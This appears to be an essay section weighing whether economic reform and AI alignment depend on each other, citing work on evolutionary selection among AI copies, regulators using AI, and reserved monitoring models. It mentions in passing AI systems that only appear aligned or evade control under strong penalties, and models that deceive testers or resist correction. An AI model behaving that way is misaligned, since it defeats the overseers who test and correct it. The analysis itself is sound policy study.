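### When AI still depends on people

People have more influence while AI systems need them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows how this dependence could favour alignment without anyone programming a system to care about people. In the paper's model, copies of the same AI can fail together because they share software and infrastructure. If people restore the helpful copies first, an AI that spends some of its resources helping people may multiply faster in the long run than one that spends everything on itself.

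Natural selection favours aligned AI only if people can tell helpful systems from harmful ones and AI needs human help to recover from failure. If AI can restore itself well enough, selection stops favouring alignment, even when people judge systems perfectly. People may also stop checking AI systems, because checking takes work and everyone shares the benefit. This is a collective-action problem like the one developers face.

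Human control also has limits in the model. Weak penalties don't deter harmful behaviour, while very strong ones can favour systems that only appear aligned or that evade control. Alignment erodes if the restrictions end and people stop rewarding helpful behaviour.

The result is a reason to set up inspection and rewards for good behaviour while AI still depends on people, but not a reason to delay technical work until the economy has changed. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, similarly treats institutional rules as alignment mechanisms that evolve alongside firms and AI, which would make it hard to tackle the technical and economic problems in a strict order.

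### Whether aligned AI could repair institutions

People have reformed economies without AI, for example by banning child labour and limiting pollution. Aligned AI could make such reforms easier. A regulator could use it to search a developer's safety case for errors, and two governments could use it to check each other's compliance with a treaty. Direct alignment would be enough for these uses, because the regulator or government would be the operator.

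But the companies being regulated can use AI too. Suppose a regulator has 20 lawyers and a company has 100. If AI makes every lawyer five times as productive, the company still has five times the regulator's legal capacity. The regulator gains on the company only if it has better AI, or if AI makes wrongdoing easier to find than to hide.

Whoever controls the best AI systems may not want regulators to have them too. A developer that profits from weak rules has little reason to help strengthen them, and a government that relies on loyal AI may not want citizens to use AI to challenge it. This is not inevitable, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for rules that would bind them.

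Chassang suggests reserving more capable models for monitoring widely used agents, much as doctors hold some antibiotics in reserve. A public body that controlled these models could use them to help people enforce rules against powerful companies, but a developer that controlled them would have an advantage over everyone else, including the government.

### Which claims survive

| Claim | Economic alignment for AI alignment | AI alignment for economic alignment |
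|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Not for direct alignment; probably for social alignment, at least in the firms that build and use AI | Not today; probably once AI does most of the work |
| Sufficient | No | No, because operators can misuse obedient AI and avoid buying socially aligned AI |
| Must come first | No, but some rules need to be in place while AI still depends on people | No |
| Helps | Probably, by reducing haste | Depends on who controls the AI |

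The best test of whether economic alignment is sufficient would compare equally capable models built with similar methods by commercial and non-commercial developers. If the non-commercial models almost never deceived their testers or resisted correction, the case for changing ownership would be much stronger. If they did so about as often as the commercial models, the problem would lie mainly in the methods.

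Economic alignment would look necessary even for direct alignment if developers found alignment methods that worked on highly capable models but repeatedly abandoned them because rivals didn't use them. If competing companies produced reliable frontier models for several years, that would be evidence that economic alignment isn't necessary for direct alignment.

The case for changing the economy first would weaken if governments passed and enforced serious limits on developers without wider reform, and strengthen if companies repeatedly got such limits repealed as their profits grew. To judge whether aligned AI helps repair institutions, it would help to know whether regulators that adopt it start winning more cases against companies that also use it.
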